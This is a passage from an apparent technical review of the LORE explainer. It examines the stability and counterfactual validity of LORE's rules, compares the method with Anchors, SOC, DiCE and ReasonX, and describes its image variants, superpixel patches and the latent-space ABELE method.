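These are the same four kinds of black box as in the aggregate table. An overall average can't be lower than all the averages it combines, so 0.073 can't be the overall average if the rows cover the same cases. Either the appendix uses fewer data sets or it calculates instability differently.

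The coverage and precision in the appendix are much closer to those of the version without merging (0.485 and 0.998) than to those of LORE_sa (0.742 and 0.772). Perhaps Guidotti and colleagues skipped the merge in the appendix experiments. That would explain the high precision but not the high instability, because the version without merging had an instability of only 0.083. A different scaling of the distances could explain the instability, but the paper does not mention one.

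The same-instance scores are also somewhat hard to interpret, because the reported standard deviation is too small for plain lists of zeros and ones. With such lists, an instance scores 0 if all five runs name the same features and at least 1 if they do not, so scores averaging 0.107 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.31. The paper reports 0.081. Guidotti and colleagues must have rescaled the lists or calculated the deviation from averages instead of individual scores. If they did not rescale the lists, the average of 0.107 means that at most 11% of instances got a different set of features in any of the runs, compared with at most 26% for LORE. The ranking of the methods may hold either way, but a reader cannot tell from the score how often the clerk would get a different rule.

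The difference in running times is easier to explain. The appendix's times of 8 to 62 seconds on three data sets are far below the overall average of 316 seconds, but they cover only support vector machines. Each explanation requires scoring about 100,000 candidates, so the total time depends heavily on how quickly the black box makes predictions. Eight seconds corresponds to 0.08 milliseconds per candidate and 316 seconds to about 3 milliseconds. A slower black box, such as a deep neural network, could plausibly account for that difference, but the paper does not break down the overall average by black box, so this is a guess. SHAP took less than a second on all three data sets.

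### Later tests

Bobek and Nalepa compared the stability of four rule-based explainers on 57 data sets in 2023. They ranked the methods on each data set, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, and averaged the ranks. Their own method, LUX, scored 3.31, Anchors 2.88, LORE 2.50 and EXPLAN 1.31. They do not mark LUX's lead as statistically significant. The ranking comes from outside the Pisa group, but Bobek and Nalepa cite the 2019 version of LORE, which fits only one tree, so their result does not test LORE_sa. The ranking also does not cover repeated runs, because they describe stability as giving similar explanations for similar instances. Repeated runs have a separate row in their table, labelled "consistency", but its figures are identical to those for agreement with SHAP. The table therefore has no separate numbers to support their claim that LUX is the most consistent method across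 repeated runs. The claim is still plausible, because LUX selects its real cases by a deterministic procedure.

*EvaluateXAI* (Awal and Roy, 2024) found that two other methods, LIME and the rule-based PyExplainer, also gave inconsistent explanations of models used in software engineering. It did not test LORE.

It is also unclear whether people who use LORE today get the more stable version. The Pisa group distributes its software as LORE_sa, and the project's PyPI page, *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*, has the words "Stable & Actionable" at the top. But for version 1.1.3, released in June 2026, the page describes a procedure with one neighbourhood and one decision tree, cites the 2018 preprint for the method, and does not mention merging. If the software works this way, the stability scores from 2022 do not apply to it. Users can check how stable the explanations are on their own data by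 explaining the same instance several times and comparing both the features and the thresholds in the rules.

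## Do the counterfactual rules change the black box's decision, and can a person act on them?

A counterfactual rule helps a refused loan applicant only if the bank accepts people who follow it. Guidotti and colleagues tested this in 2018 by building counterfactual instances from LORE's rules and comparing the black box's answer with the local tree's. The two agreed on only 58.8% of these instances, although the trees had a fidelity of 0.993 on the synthetic neighbours they were fitted on.

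### Why four in ten failed

The test was part of the comparison between LORE's genetic algorithm and simpler sources of neighbours. The last column gives the F1 score on the neighbours that satisfy a counterfactual rule.

| Source of Z | Agreement on counterfactual instances | Agreement on inputs covered by counterfactual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 0.588 | 0.756 |
| The 100 nearest real cases | 0.349 | 0.583 |
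| Nearest cases plus random inputs | 0.494 | 0.712 |
| The same, reduced by instance selection | 0.501 | 0.708 |
| The same, balanced by oversampling | 0.491 | 0.733 |

LORE does best in both columns. Oversampling, which had a slightly higher hit rate than LORE, is almost 0.1 behind it on counterfactual instances.

The likely cause is that these instances lie just past the tree's threshold, as with the applicant whom the tree accepts just above 900 but the bank accepts only above 930.

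In that example, the tree splits at 900, halfway between a refused neighbour at 860 and an accepted one at 940. If the bank's own threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between them, an income just above 900 is enough only half the time. With a denser sample that has neighbours at 896 and 904, the advice would still fail half the time, but the income would fall short by at most 4 instead of 40. A rule that requires two such changes would work only a quarter of the time if the two errors were independent.

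This calculation shows how a tree can match the bank's decision on every neighbour and still give advice that works no more than half the time. It can't fully explain the score of 0.588, because some rules change a category such as job, which has no threshold to misplace. The 2018 version also used a different tree-learning program from LORE_sa's, and that program may place its thresholds elsewhere. The score doesn't distinguish an applicant who needed another 4 from one who needed another 400.

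LORE's scores in the second column have a standard deviation of 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.43 for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean. About three quarters of the scores must therefore be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The scores near 0 are unexpected, because a leaf normally carries the majority class of its neighbours, so the tree should agree with the black box on at least half of those neighbours. These scores may come from rules that cover no neighbours, or from people for whom LORE found no counterfactual rule. The preprint does not explain how it scores such cases.

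### Checking the advice with the bank

Guidotti and colleagues do not report how often LORE_sa discards a counterfactual instance after checking it with the black box. LORE_sa starts again in 0.4% of cases, but because of a different check, which tests whether the tree and the black box agree about x.

The check also does not remove the rule. In the 2022 paper's description, the algorithm returns every counterfactual rule it selects from the tree, and the query to the black box affects only the concrete example. The applicant in the loan case could therefore still read {age ≤ 25, sex = male, income > 900} → grant after the bank's classifier had refused him at an income of 901, and the missing example would be the only sign of a problem.

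More queries could often correct the advice. If the bank accepts this applicant at 940, repeatedly halving the interval between 901 and 940 would locate the threshold of 930 to within 1 in about six queries. LORE already assumes that it can query the black box as often as necessary, so the extra computation would be negligible. Neither version includes this step.

Even a successful check confirms the result for only one data point. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish between weak and strong validity. Under weak validity, replacing the old values with the new ones changes the instance's class. Under strong validity, every instance that contains the new values gets a different class from the original, whatever its other values are.

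Amgoud and Cooper's outing classifier shows the difference between weak and strong validity. It predicts the cinema for a friend who likes reading on a freezing day. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would predict the mountains, so this change is weakly valid. It is not strongly valid, because on a mild day the classifier still predicts the cinema for a friend who likes skiing. A change to hot weather is strongly valid, because the classifier then always predicts the beach. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can guarantee strong validity for every instance if it must always return an explanation and may use only values that the instance does not already have.

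The claim in a full LORE rule falls between these two standards. According to the income rule, the bank accepts all men aged 25 or under who earn more than 900. LORE_sa tests this on one applicant at the edge of that group. This is a demanding test of the threshold, but passing it does not show that the bank would also accept a 19-year-old man with an income of 2,000.

### Ruling out changes that nobody can make

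A valid counterfactual can still be useless to the applicant. LORE_sa accepts a set U of constraints, each requiring that a feature keep its present value, not increase, or not decrease. For the 22-year-old man, the constraint sex = male removes the rule about being a woman and leaves only the income rule.

The method applies the constraints before it counts changes, so it can still return rules with two changes if the constraints exclude all the rules with one.

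The formal test is stricter than it should be. Guidotti and colleagues require a rule's premise to imply the constraints on every feature it mentions. This works for categories, because a premise that contains sex = male implies the constraint sex = male. But a premise with age ≤ 25 does not imply the constraint age = 22, so the test rejects the income rule for a 22-year-old applicant, even though following it would leave his age unchanged. All four paths to "grant" in his tree mention age, so he gets no counterfactual rules.

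A better test would ask whether a rule and the constraints can hold together. This table shows what each test returns for the loan applicant:

| Constraint | Premise must imply it | Premise must be compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| sex = male | higher income | higher income |
| age = 22 | nothing | higher income; being a woman |
| age ≥ 22 | being over 25 with a car; being over 25 with an income above 1,500 | higher income; being a woman |

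The strangest result is in the last row, where the applicant's age is not allowed to decrease. The implication test discards the rule that only requires a higher income and keeps two that require him to get older, because age > 25 implies age ≥ 22.

The experiments may have used a looser test than the printed implication test. Guidotti and colleagues fixed age on three data sets and still obtained between 1.6 and 1.8 counterfactual rules per explanation. Under the implication test, the trees could yield that many rules only if enough of their paths had no condition on age.

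The constraints also exclude only the changes that whoever wrote them thought to rule out. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network rates a 20-year-old African-American man as being at high risk of reoffending. Without constraints, the counterfactual rules include a different age, sex or race. With age, race and sex fixed, the remaining rules call for fewer prior arrests, or for more days between the screening and the arrest. The paper presents these as the actionable alternatives, but the defendant can't change either, because both describe his past. A further constraint that the number of prior arrests cannot decrease would have excluded the first alternative.

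### How many changes, and how large?

The 2022 paper compares LORE_sa with SOC, an optimisation method for finding counterfactual instances. Each cell below gives the average number of counterfactuals per explanation, followed by the average number of changes each counterfactual requires.

| Data set | SOC | LORE_sa | LORE_sa with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.6 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 2.2 |
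| Bank | 3.5 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Churn | 8.4 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.3 |
| COMPAS | 5.2 / 2.9 | 3.5 / 1.1 | 1.8 / 1.3 |

LORE_sa requires fewer changes than SOC on every data set, with or without constraints. SOC tends to adjust several numbers slightly, and some of its suggestions are impossible. For the defendant in the previous example, it proposed an age of 17.31 and 4.34 prior arrests.

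The comparison favours LORE_sa in how it counts changes. For SOC, it counts the changes made in concrete instances, while for LORE_sa it counts the rule conditions that the original instance violates. It includes a rule even if the instance built from it doesn't change the black box's decision, so some of LORE_sa's short recommendations may not work.

Constraints add between 0.2 and 0.9 to the number of changes a counterfactual rule requires, depending on the data set. On the Bank data, where only age was fixed, they also raise the number of rules from 1.4 to 1.6. According to the paper's text, constraints lead to fewer counterfactuals, which is wrong for this data set. The increase is possible because excluding one rule that requires a single change can leave several rules tied at two changes.

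When the same results are grouped by black box, the constraints appear to add more changes, between 0.9 and 1.3. The totals of 2.2 to 2.5 are well above those for Bank and COMPAS. Both sets of averages could describe the same cases only if most of those cases came from Adult and Churn.

A second comparison measures the counterfactual instances themselves and adds a brute-force search. Lower scores are better in every column.

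| Method | Distance from x | Distance to the nearest real case | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.170 | 0.166 | 1.074 |
| Brute-force search | 0.056 | 0.067 | 1.221 |
| LORE_sa | 0.093 | 0.026 | 1.007 |
| LORE_sa without merging | 0.111 | 0.019 | 1.060 |

The first column uses the same distance function as LORE's generator, and the second excludes x from the real cases. The outlier score comes from an isolation forest, a standard algorithm for detecting unusual data points.

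The brute-force search finds the smallest changes. LORE_sa's are about two thirds larger, as one would expect from a method that looks first for the fewest changed features and only then for the nearest values. LORE_sa's best result in this part of the paper is that its counterfactual instances are much closer to real cases than those of either competitor. However, it withholds instances that fail the check with the black box, so its averages presumably cover only those that passed. Giving no answer in difficult cases can improve a method's results on such measures, and the paper does not report how many people were left without a counterfactual instance.

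### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

In 2019, Laugel and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a counterfactual may lie in a region that real data don't support. The black box still assigns it a class, as a classifier does for any input.

Suppose the bank has never had an applicant under 20 who earns more than 3,000. Its classifier might still accept anyone in this group, as a side effect of how it fits the older applicants. An explainer could then recommend that a 19-year-old earn 3,001. Checking this advice with the black box does not reveal the problem, because the classifier does accept such an applicant. Only a comparison with real cases can show that the acceptance is not based on any similar applicants.

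The distance from a counterfactual instance to the nearest real case ignores that case's decision. If the clerk's income rises from 800 to 901, the nearest real person may be another clerk who earns 890 and whom the bank refused. The counterfactual instance would then score very well even with no accepted applicant nearby. Measuring the distance to the nearest real case that the bank accepted would be more informative. LORE_sa's low figure of 0.026 therefore shows that its counterfactual instances resemble real people, but not whether those people got the loan.

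LORE is exposed to this problem because it can build the "phantom branches" that Bobek and Nalepa described, which are branches of the tree based entirely on generated inputs. The tree's leaves do not record whether any real case falls inside them. LORE also does not need the bank's training data, so it would often have no real cases to check the leaves against.

An applicant who only needs the loan may not care why the classifier accepts them, as long as the same classifier handles their next application. But an acceptance that is not supported by data is no evidence that they are creditworthy, and it may be reversed when the bank retrains its model or a loan officer reviews the file.

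### Querying a tree under constraints

ReasonX searches for counterfactuals that satisfy a set of conditions all at once. Two papers from 2023 presented early versions, and State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) give the full account in *REASONX*. Ruggieri and Turini also worked on LORE. ReasonX takes an existing decision tree, which can be the model itself, a surrogate for the whole model, or a local surrogate like LORE's, and does not generate neighbours. State and colleagues list LORE as a method without constraints, which is true of the 2019 version they cite but not of LORE_sa.

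The program translates each path of the tree into linear equations and inequalities. The user describes a factual instance F, asks for a contrastive instance CE in another class, and adds any conditions that link the two. For the refused loan applicant, a query could contain these conditions:

```
F.age = 22    F.sex = male    F.income = 800    F.car = no
CE.age = F.age
CE.sex = F.sex
```

ReasonX combines the conditions with every path to "grant" and discards contradictory combinations, a check that LORE_sa's formula lacks. It does this with constraint logic programming, a technique for reasoning with logical rules and numerical constraints together. The two paths for people over 25 conflict with CE.age = 22, and the path for women conflicts with CE.sex = male. The path for young men is compatible with all the conditions, so the answer is a 22-year-old man with an income above 900.

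State and colleagues demonstrate the same process on artificial data with two features. Their factual instance has the values 1,100 and 661 and belongs to class 0. When they ask for instances of class 1, ReasonX returns two regions. If the second feature must stay at 661, one answer remains, in which the first feature is above 466 and at most 1,004. If the first feature must stay at 1,100, ReasonX returns "No answer". This result is useful because the user learns that changing the second feature alone would not be enough, at least according to the tree.

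In ReasonX, the factual instance can describe a group instead of a single person. If a user leaves the income open or gives it a range, ReasonX returns counterfactuals for the whole group. It can also look for the closest counterfactual under a chosen distance and relate several trees to each other.

Advice from a counterfactual rule can fail once the model is retrained. In one demonstration, State and colleagues split the Adult data in half, trained a tree on each half to imitate a model before and after retraining, and asked what would move a 61-year-old man into the higher income class. For the first tree, the nearest answer was a capital gain of 5,095.51, just past its threshold of 5,095.5. The second tree's threshold was 5,119, so the same advice would have failed. When they required both trees to predict the higher class, ReasonX returned two ranges, from 5,119 to 5,316.5 and above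 7,073.5. A rule's upper limit therefore matters as well as its lower one, because a man who aimed for 5,200 and ended up with 6,000 would satisfy neither rule.

When the tree is only a surrogate, ReasonX can also estimate how often the black box agrees with a counterfactual rule. It draws 10,000 points evenly from the region that the rule describes, queries the black box on each, and reports the share that receives the class the rule predicts. This tests far more of the rule than LORE_sa's single query. ReasonX gives an estimate only if every categorical feature has a fixed value and every numerical feature has an upper and a lower limit.

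The limits can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the rule is income > 900 → grant, but the bank's real threshold is 930. If the user caps income at 3,000, the rule is wrong for 30 of the 2,100 units it covers, so its estimated fidelity is about 0.99. If the cap is 1,000, the rule is wrong for 30 of 100 units and the estimate falls to 0.70. The bank refuses an applicant who earns 901 in both cases, so an applicant would need a test of the specific advice as well as a test of the region. Sampling evenly across the range also ignores correlations between features, as State and colleagues acknowledge, so the estimate includes combinations that rarely occur among real people.

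State and colleagues evaluated ReasonX on 100 test instances from each of five income and credit data sets, using trees with at most three levels. With local surrogates, the share of instances for which ReasonX produced an answer ranged from 65% on a German credit data set to 100% on two others. The German trees had a fidelity of 0.952, so low fidelity does not explain the missing answers. State and colleagues suggest that some neighbourhoods were too narrow to cross the decision boundary, which would leave the tree without a path to the other class. Their generator varied only the continuous features, so the 65% figure does not apply to LORE, but here too high fidelity did not guarantee a usable counterfactual.

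They also compared ReasonX with DiCE, a program that searches for a varied set of counterfactual instances. On the Adult data, using a surrogate tree for the whole model, they measured the average distance to the nearest counterfactual:

| Method | Share of instances with an answer | Distance, no constraints | Distance, race and sex fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, five counterfactuals | 1.00 | 0.821 | 0.532 |
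| ReasonX, tree of depth 3 | 0.96 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| ReasonX, tree of depth 5 | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

Fixing race and sex hardly changes the distance between an instance and its counterfactual in ReasonX. Even with these constraints, a tree of depth 5 gives more than 12 counterfactual rules per instance, so another nearby counterfactual is usually available.

DiCE's distances are larger partly because it trades closeness for variety. It also searches with the black box, whereas ReasonX finds the nearest point that changes the tree's prediction. In this comparison, an instance counts as answered if ReasonX returns a result, and the published table does not show how often that result also changed the black box's decision. ReasonX's nearest points lie on or just past the tree's thresholds. LORE's counterfactual instances were in the same position in 2018, and four in ten of them failed.

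## How do these rules compare with Anchors?

An anchor and a LORE factual rule are both if-then rules that the instance satisfies and that lead to its class. Anchors returns a rule only after testing how often the black box's predictions match it, whereas LORE returns whichever path the instance follows in the local tree.

### A target for precision

Anchors tests its rules on inputs from a perturbation distribution D, which specifies how to draw variations of the instance x. For a rule A and a black box b, Ribeiro and colleagues define precision and coverage as follows:

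- prec(A) = the probability that b(z) = b(x), for an input z drawn from D that satisfies A
- cov(A) = the probability that an input z drawn from D satisfies A

Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet this condition:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The target τ is 0.95 in the Anchors experiments, and δ is a small permitted risk of error. Anchors can't calculate precision exactly, so it queries the black box on samples to estimate it. Suppose the bank gives the clerk's decision to 97 of 100 sampled applicants who satisfy a rule. The true precision could still be below 0.95, so Anchors draws more samples. If the bank gives that decision to 970 of 1,000, the rule almost certainly meets the target. When a rule falls short, Anchors adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision and tests again. This search relies on short rules usually covering more cases,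 rather than maximising coverage directly.

Unlike Anchors, LORE has no precision target. It returns the clerk's path through the tree whether 99% or 60% of the neighbours in that leaf share the clerk's class, and the rule looks the same in both cases.

The 95% applies only to inputs drawn from D. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values in the rule fixed and copy the rest of the row from a real case in a validation set. A sampled applicant's age and education therefore come from the same person, unless the rule fixes one of them. LORE's mutation draws each value separately, so it loses the connections between them. But Anchors needs real cases to sample from, and these can be very different from x.

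A fixed target also works badly when one decision is very common. If a bank refuses 96% of applicants, the empty rule, which has no conditions, has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 1. By the definition above, it is the best possible anchor for every refused applicant, even though it explains nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the models in their tabular examples on balanced versions of the data, which avoids this problem. LORE instead tries to balance the two classes within each neighbourhood, so its tree usually needs conditions that distinguish them.

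### One borrower, two rules

Guidotti and colleagues (2018) show what both methods return for the same borrower in the German credit data:

| Method | Factual rule |
|---|---|
| LORE | {credit amount > 836, housing = own, other debtors = none, credit history = critical account} → 0 |
| Anchors | {credit history = critical account, duration between 0 and 18 months} → 0 |

Only the condition on credit history appears in both rules. Both rules can still be correct, because the borrower satisfies both and each may be sufficient for the decision in its own sample.

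LORE also returns two counterfactual rules, each of which changes one feature. The borrower would move to class 1 with a credit amount of 836 or less, or with a credit history of "all paid back". LORE keeps every counterfactual rule with the fewest changes, so it would also have returned a rule for changing only the housing or only the other debtors if that change had altered the tree's prediction. The conditions on housing and other debtors are therefore either unnecessary or matter only in combination with another change. Anchors is less likely to include unnecessary conditions, because it stops adding conditions once the rule reaches the target.

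The preprint does not state which class is "good" and which is "bad", but in LIME's explanation for the same borrower, a longer loan would push the prediction towards class 1, which suggests that 1 means "bad". If so, the counterfactual rules are strange, because borrowing very little or having repaid all earlier credit would turn a good creditor into a bad one. An auditor would want to investigate this, first by querying the black box, because LORE's counterfactual instances often failed that check in 2018.

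The anchor gives no such guidance. A borrower with the same credit history and a 24-month loan falls outside the anchor and could belong to either class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a condition in one of their rules fails, the reader does not have enough information to predict the model's output.

LORE's tree splits at 836 because that value separated the synthetic neighbours well. The 18 in the Anchors rule is the limit of an interval, because Anchors divides every continuous feature into intervals before it starts, a step called discretisation, and can only use their limits.

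This can make a good rule impossible. Suppose the intervals for income end at 700, 1,000 and 1,500, and the bank refuses everyone who earns 930 or less. The clerk's income of 800 falls in the interval from 700 to 1,000. If incomes are spread evenly within it, the bank refuses 230 of every 300 people there, so the precision of the income condition is about 0.77. Anchors then has to add conditions on features the bank ignores, which can raise precision only by selecting people with lower incomes within the interval. LORE's tree can split close to 930 if it has neighbours on both sides.

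Later research has worked on this weakness. *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) examines how the choice of intervals affects anchors. Amoukou and Brunel's Minimal Sufficient Rules (2022) need no intervals, which makes them an alternative to both decision trees and anchors with preset intervals. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), they resemble anchors for tabular data but handle continuous features directly, and they also work for models that predict a number.

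Anchors gives a shorter rule than LORE for the German borrower, but a longer one, with many features, for the 20-year-old defendant in the 2022 paper. Guidotti and colleagues call the longer rule "unnecessarily complex". That would be true only if a shorter rule also reached 95% precision, which they do not test. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that instances near the decision boundary may need longer anchors.

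Across the data sets and black boxes in the 2022 paper, rules from Anchors and the original LORE have almost the same average length, at 4.95 and 4.92 conditions respectively. The standard deviations are 8.2 for Anchors and 3.7 for LORE, so a minority of anchors must be very long.

### Ten runs on the same person

In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each instance and compared each method's rules using the Jaccard index, applied to features instead of cases. For example, a rule with age, job and income and another with age, income and car share two of four distinct features, so they score 0.5. Each cell gives LORE's average first and Anchors' second.

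| Black box | German | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Neural network | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.65 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.67 |

LORE scores higher than Anchors in all nine cells, averaging 0.77 against 0.63. Its lead is 0.04 or less in four cells, including all three for COMPAS. The standard deviations are between 0.12 and 0.21, so these small leads mean little for any one person.

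The largest gap is for the support vector machine on German. Anchors' score of 0.32 there is about what two rules with two features each would get if they shared one feature. One possible reason is that the support vector machine put nearly all borrowers in the same class. Many conditions would then have reached 95%, and Anchors would have had little basis for choosing among them. The preprint does not report the class proportions, so this is a guess. Without that cell, Anchors' average rises to 0.67, while LORE's stays at 0.77.

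The index covers only the features in a rule, not their thresholds. This favours LORE, because its thresholds come from a new sample in each run and can change even when the features stay the same. Anchors fixes its interval limits in advance, so a feature that reappears in a later run can have only a few different limits.

The 2022 experiments give the same ranking. Anchors had a same-instance instability of 0.651, compared with 0.259 for LORE and 0.107 for LORE_sa. Anchors' instability between neighbours was 0.174, higher than for either version of LORE but far lower than for LIME, SHAP, MAPLE or BRL.

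Evidence from outside the Pisa group is less favourable to LORE. Bobek and Nalepa ranked Anchors above the original LORE for similar instances, whereas the Pisa group ranked Anchors below it. For repeated runs, the evidence that LORE does better comes from the Pisa group's own tests.

### Precision and coverage

In the 2018 preprint, Guidotti and colleagues compare the rules' precision and coverage in box plots. They conclude that LORE's precision was very similar to Anchors', although LORE had no precision target to meet, and that its coverage was consistently better. The coverage result is more reliable because they measured coverage on the same test set of real people for both methods, but precision on each method's own neighbourhood.

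In 2022 they measured both on the neighbourhoods:

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.912 | 0.284 | 0.433 |
| LORE | 0.993 | 0.492 | 0.657 |
| LORE_sa without merging | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.615 |
| LORE_sa | 0.772 | 0.742 | 0.694 |

According to the paper's text, LORE_sa, LORE_sa without merging, and LORE all beat Anchors on both measures. In the table, this is true of LORE and LORE_sa without merging, but LORE_sa's precision of 0.772 is 0.14 lower than Anchors'. That figure is doubtful, because it does not fit LORE_sa's near-perfect fidelity.

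The harmonic means also seem to have been calculated in different ways. Those for Anchors and LORE follow from the averages in the table. The same calculation gives 0.757 for LORE_sa, rather than the reported 0.694, and 0.653 for the version without merging, rather than the reported 0.615. The reported values are lower, so the differences do not favour LORE_sa, but they are another reason to treat the table with caution.

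A more serious problem is that coverage refers to a different set of inputs for each method. LORE generates inputs close to x, so a rule about x will cover many of them. The clerk's rule, {age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900} → deny, might cover 490 of 1,000 synthetic neighbours (0.49) but only 30 of 1,000 real applicants (0.03). Anchors draws on the whole validation set, so if its coverage of 0.284 refers to those draws, the average anchor applies to more than a quarter of all cases. The 2022 figures therefore cannot show which method's rules are more general.

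Anchors' precision of 0.912 is also surprising because it is below the 95% target. The standard deviation of 0.21 is too large for all the rules to have narrowly missed the target. For example, it would result if 85% of the anchors were always right and the other 15% were right on only 41% of the inputs they covered. The permitted risk δ is an unlikely explanation, because a rule that passes by chance will usually be only slightly below the target. Either the search sometimes returned rules that had never met the target, or Guidotti and colleagues scored the rules on inputs from a different distribution. They do not discuss the shortfall.

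### How fair is the comparison?

LORE's developers ran both comparisons, and some of their choices favoured it. In 2018 they kept LIME's best score from several settings, but ran Anchors only with a target of 95%. In 2022 they used default settings for every method. LORE_sa's defaults came partly from experiments on COMPAS, one of the data sets in the comparison, and Anchors had no such tuning.

Anchors lets the user trade coverage for precision, so a single setting shows only one of the possible trade-offs. A better test, which neither paper includes, would adjust Anchors' precision target until its rules were as precise as LORE's on the same held-out cases, and then compare coverage.

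The 2022 paper also ranks six explainers by their combined results for silhouette, fidelity, complexity and instability. LORE_sa has the best average rank, at 2.19, and Anchors comes second with 3.12. But the silhouette score favours a kind of neighbourhood that LORE_sa's generator tends to produce and Anchors does not need. Anchors' silhouette score of 0.116, against 0.569 for LORE_sa, lowers its average rank but does not show that its rules are worse.

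Neither method is faster in every case. These are the average times in seconds for one explanation of a support vector machine, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.5 (6.4) | 101.6 (203.7) | 2.8 (0.8) |
| LORE_sa | 8.0 (0.4) | 62.5 (4.6) | 7.8 (0.2) |

LORE_sa scores a fixed number of candidates, so its running time hardly varies. Anchors keeps sampling until its estimates reach a set confidence level, which can take a long time if several conditions are about equally good or a rule's precision is close to the target. On the Adult dataset, some explanations must have taken many minutes.

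*MAnchors* (2025) speeds up Anchors' search by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new inputs. It first transfers a stored rule to the new input by substituting that input's features. If the rule is broad but imprecise, the method adds conditions to make it narrower and more precise.

### When is each method preferable?

LORE is more useful to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, because an anchor contains nothing about other outcomes. LORE is also the only one of the two that works without real cases to sample from, and it is safer when a decision depends on an exact threshold or when the black box gives nearly everyone the same answer.

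Anchors suits someone who wants to apply a rule to further cases, such as an auditor checking how a bank treats a whole group of applicants. The auditor can choose the precision the rule must reach and knows which distribution that precision is measured over. LORE provides neither the choice of precision nor a known distribution. In the 2018 experiments on Adult, about one LORE rule in ten had a fidelity score near zero on the neighbours it covered, and a reader could not have identified these rules from their content alone.

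LORE could also use this test from Anchors. After extracting the factual rule from the tree, it could draw new inputs that satisfy the premise, query the black box on them, and report the share that receive the predicted class. If the share were too low, it could add conditions, as *MAnchors* does with its stored rules. A thousand extra queries would often be enough, compared with the about 10,000 candidates that the 2018 version of LORE already scores for each explanation.

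## How does the method work on images?

A rule about age and income is readable because each feature means something by itself, but a single pixel does not. A 28 by 28 pixel picture of a handwritten digit has 784 features, and a rule such as {pixel 412 > 130, pixel 96 ≤ 20} → 9 would not help anyone understand why a classifier returned "nine". The rule could also stop applying if the digit moved slightly to the left. Generating neighbours is just as difficult, because changing pixels independently produces specks of noise and hardly ever another digit.

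LORE needs other features for images. LORE_sa uses patches of the image, while ABELE, a related method, uses the latent space of an autoencoder, a compressed representation from which a neural network can rebuild the image.

### Rules about patches

On images, LORE_sa follows LIME. It divides the image into patches of adjacent, similar pixels, called superpixels, and records each patch as 1 if present and 0 if blank. This turns the image into a row in a table, so the rest of the method works as before. The genetic algorithm creates neighbours by blanking out patches, and the local tree tests which patches are present.

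In one example, the black box is a random forest trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a picture of a nine, LORE_sa gives the factual rule {patches s₄, s₆ and s₈ present} → 9. According to one counterfactual rule, the forest would have returned "four" if patch s₆ had been blank. The explanation highlights the patches on the picture to show which strokes the rule refers to.

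Every patch is present in the original, so every neighbour is the original with parts missing. The counterfactual rules can therefore only describe removing patches, not adding something, such as a stroke across the top that would turn a four into a nine. The number of possible neighbours is also small. A picture with nine patches has only 2⁹ = 512 versions, fewer than the 1,000 neighbours that LORE normally generates, so a program could query the black box on all of them without any genetic search.

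The main weakness is that a picture with blank patches may be unlike anything in the black box's training data, in which case the black box's output is an extrapolation, as it is for loan applicants who could not exist. The explanation also depends on where the segmentation program draws the borders between patches.

Patches also show only where in an image something matters. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) notes that patch methods are limited to attributes with a particular location, and that heat maps do not show whether colour, pattern or texture affected the decision. The rules in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, by Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, contain more information because they combine pixel values with probabilities for patches, but they describe the whole classifier rather than one decision.

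### Generating neighbours in a latent space

ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars) avoids blank patches by generating complete new images. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which dates from a 2019 conference paper.

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks together to make the rebuilt image as similar to the original as possible. For MNIST, Guidotti and colleagues used four latent features, so the encoder turns 784 pixel values into four numbers. A small change to one of these numbers can alter the whole digit, for example by making it lean further.

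In an ordinary autoencoder, a random point in the latent space may decode to a meaningless picture. ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which adds a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a latent point comes from a chosen probability distribution or from the encoder. The encoder learns to produce points that the discriminator misclassifies, so the encoded images come to follow the chosen distribution. New points from that distribution should then decode to plausible images.

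ABELE explains the classification of an image x as follows:

1. Encode x as a latent point z.
2. Generate latent points near z with a genetic algorithm, some for the same class as x and some for other classes.
3. Discard the points that the discriminator scores below 0.5.
4. Decode the remaining points into images and classify these with the black box.
5. Fit a decision tree to the latent points, using the black box's classes as labels.
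6. Read a factual rule and counterfactual rules from the tree, as LORE does.

The resulting rules are unreadable because the latent features have no names. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, print one for a picture that a classifier labelled as a melanocytic nevus, a common mole:

- **Factual rule:** {f₇ > −1.01, f₉₉ ≤ 0.07, f₂₂₅ > −0.75, f₂₅₅ ≤ −0.02, f₂₃₈ > 0.15, f₁₃₇ ≤ −0.14} → nevus
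- **Counterfactual rule:** {f₇ ≤ −1.01} → basal cell carcinoma

Lowering feature 7 is enough to change the local tree's prediction from mole to skin cancer, but a doctor cannot tell what feature 7 represents. Metta and colleagues intend such rules for internal use only.

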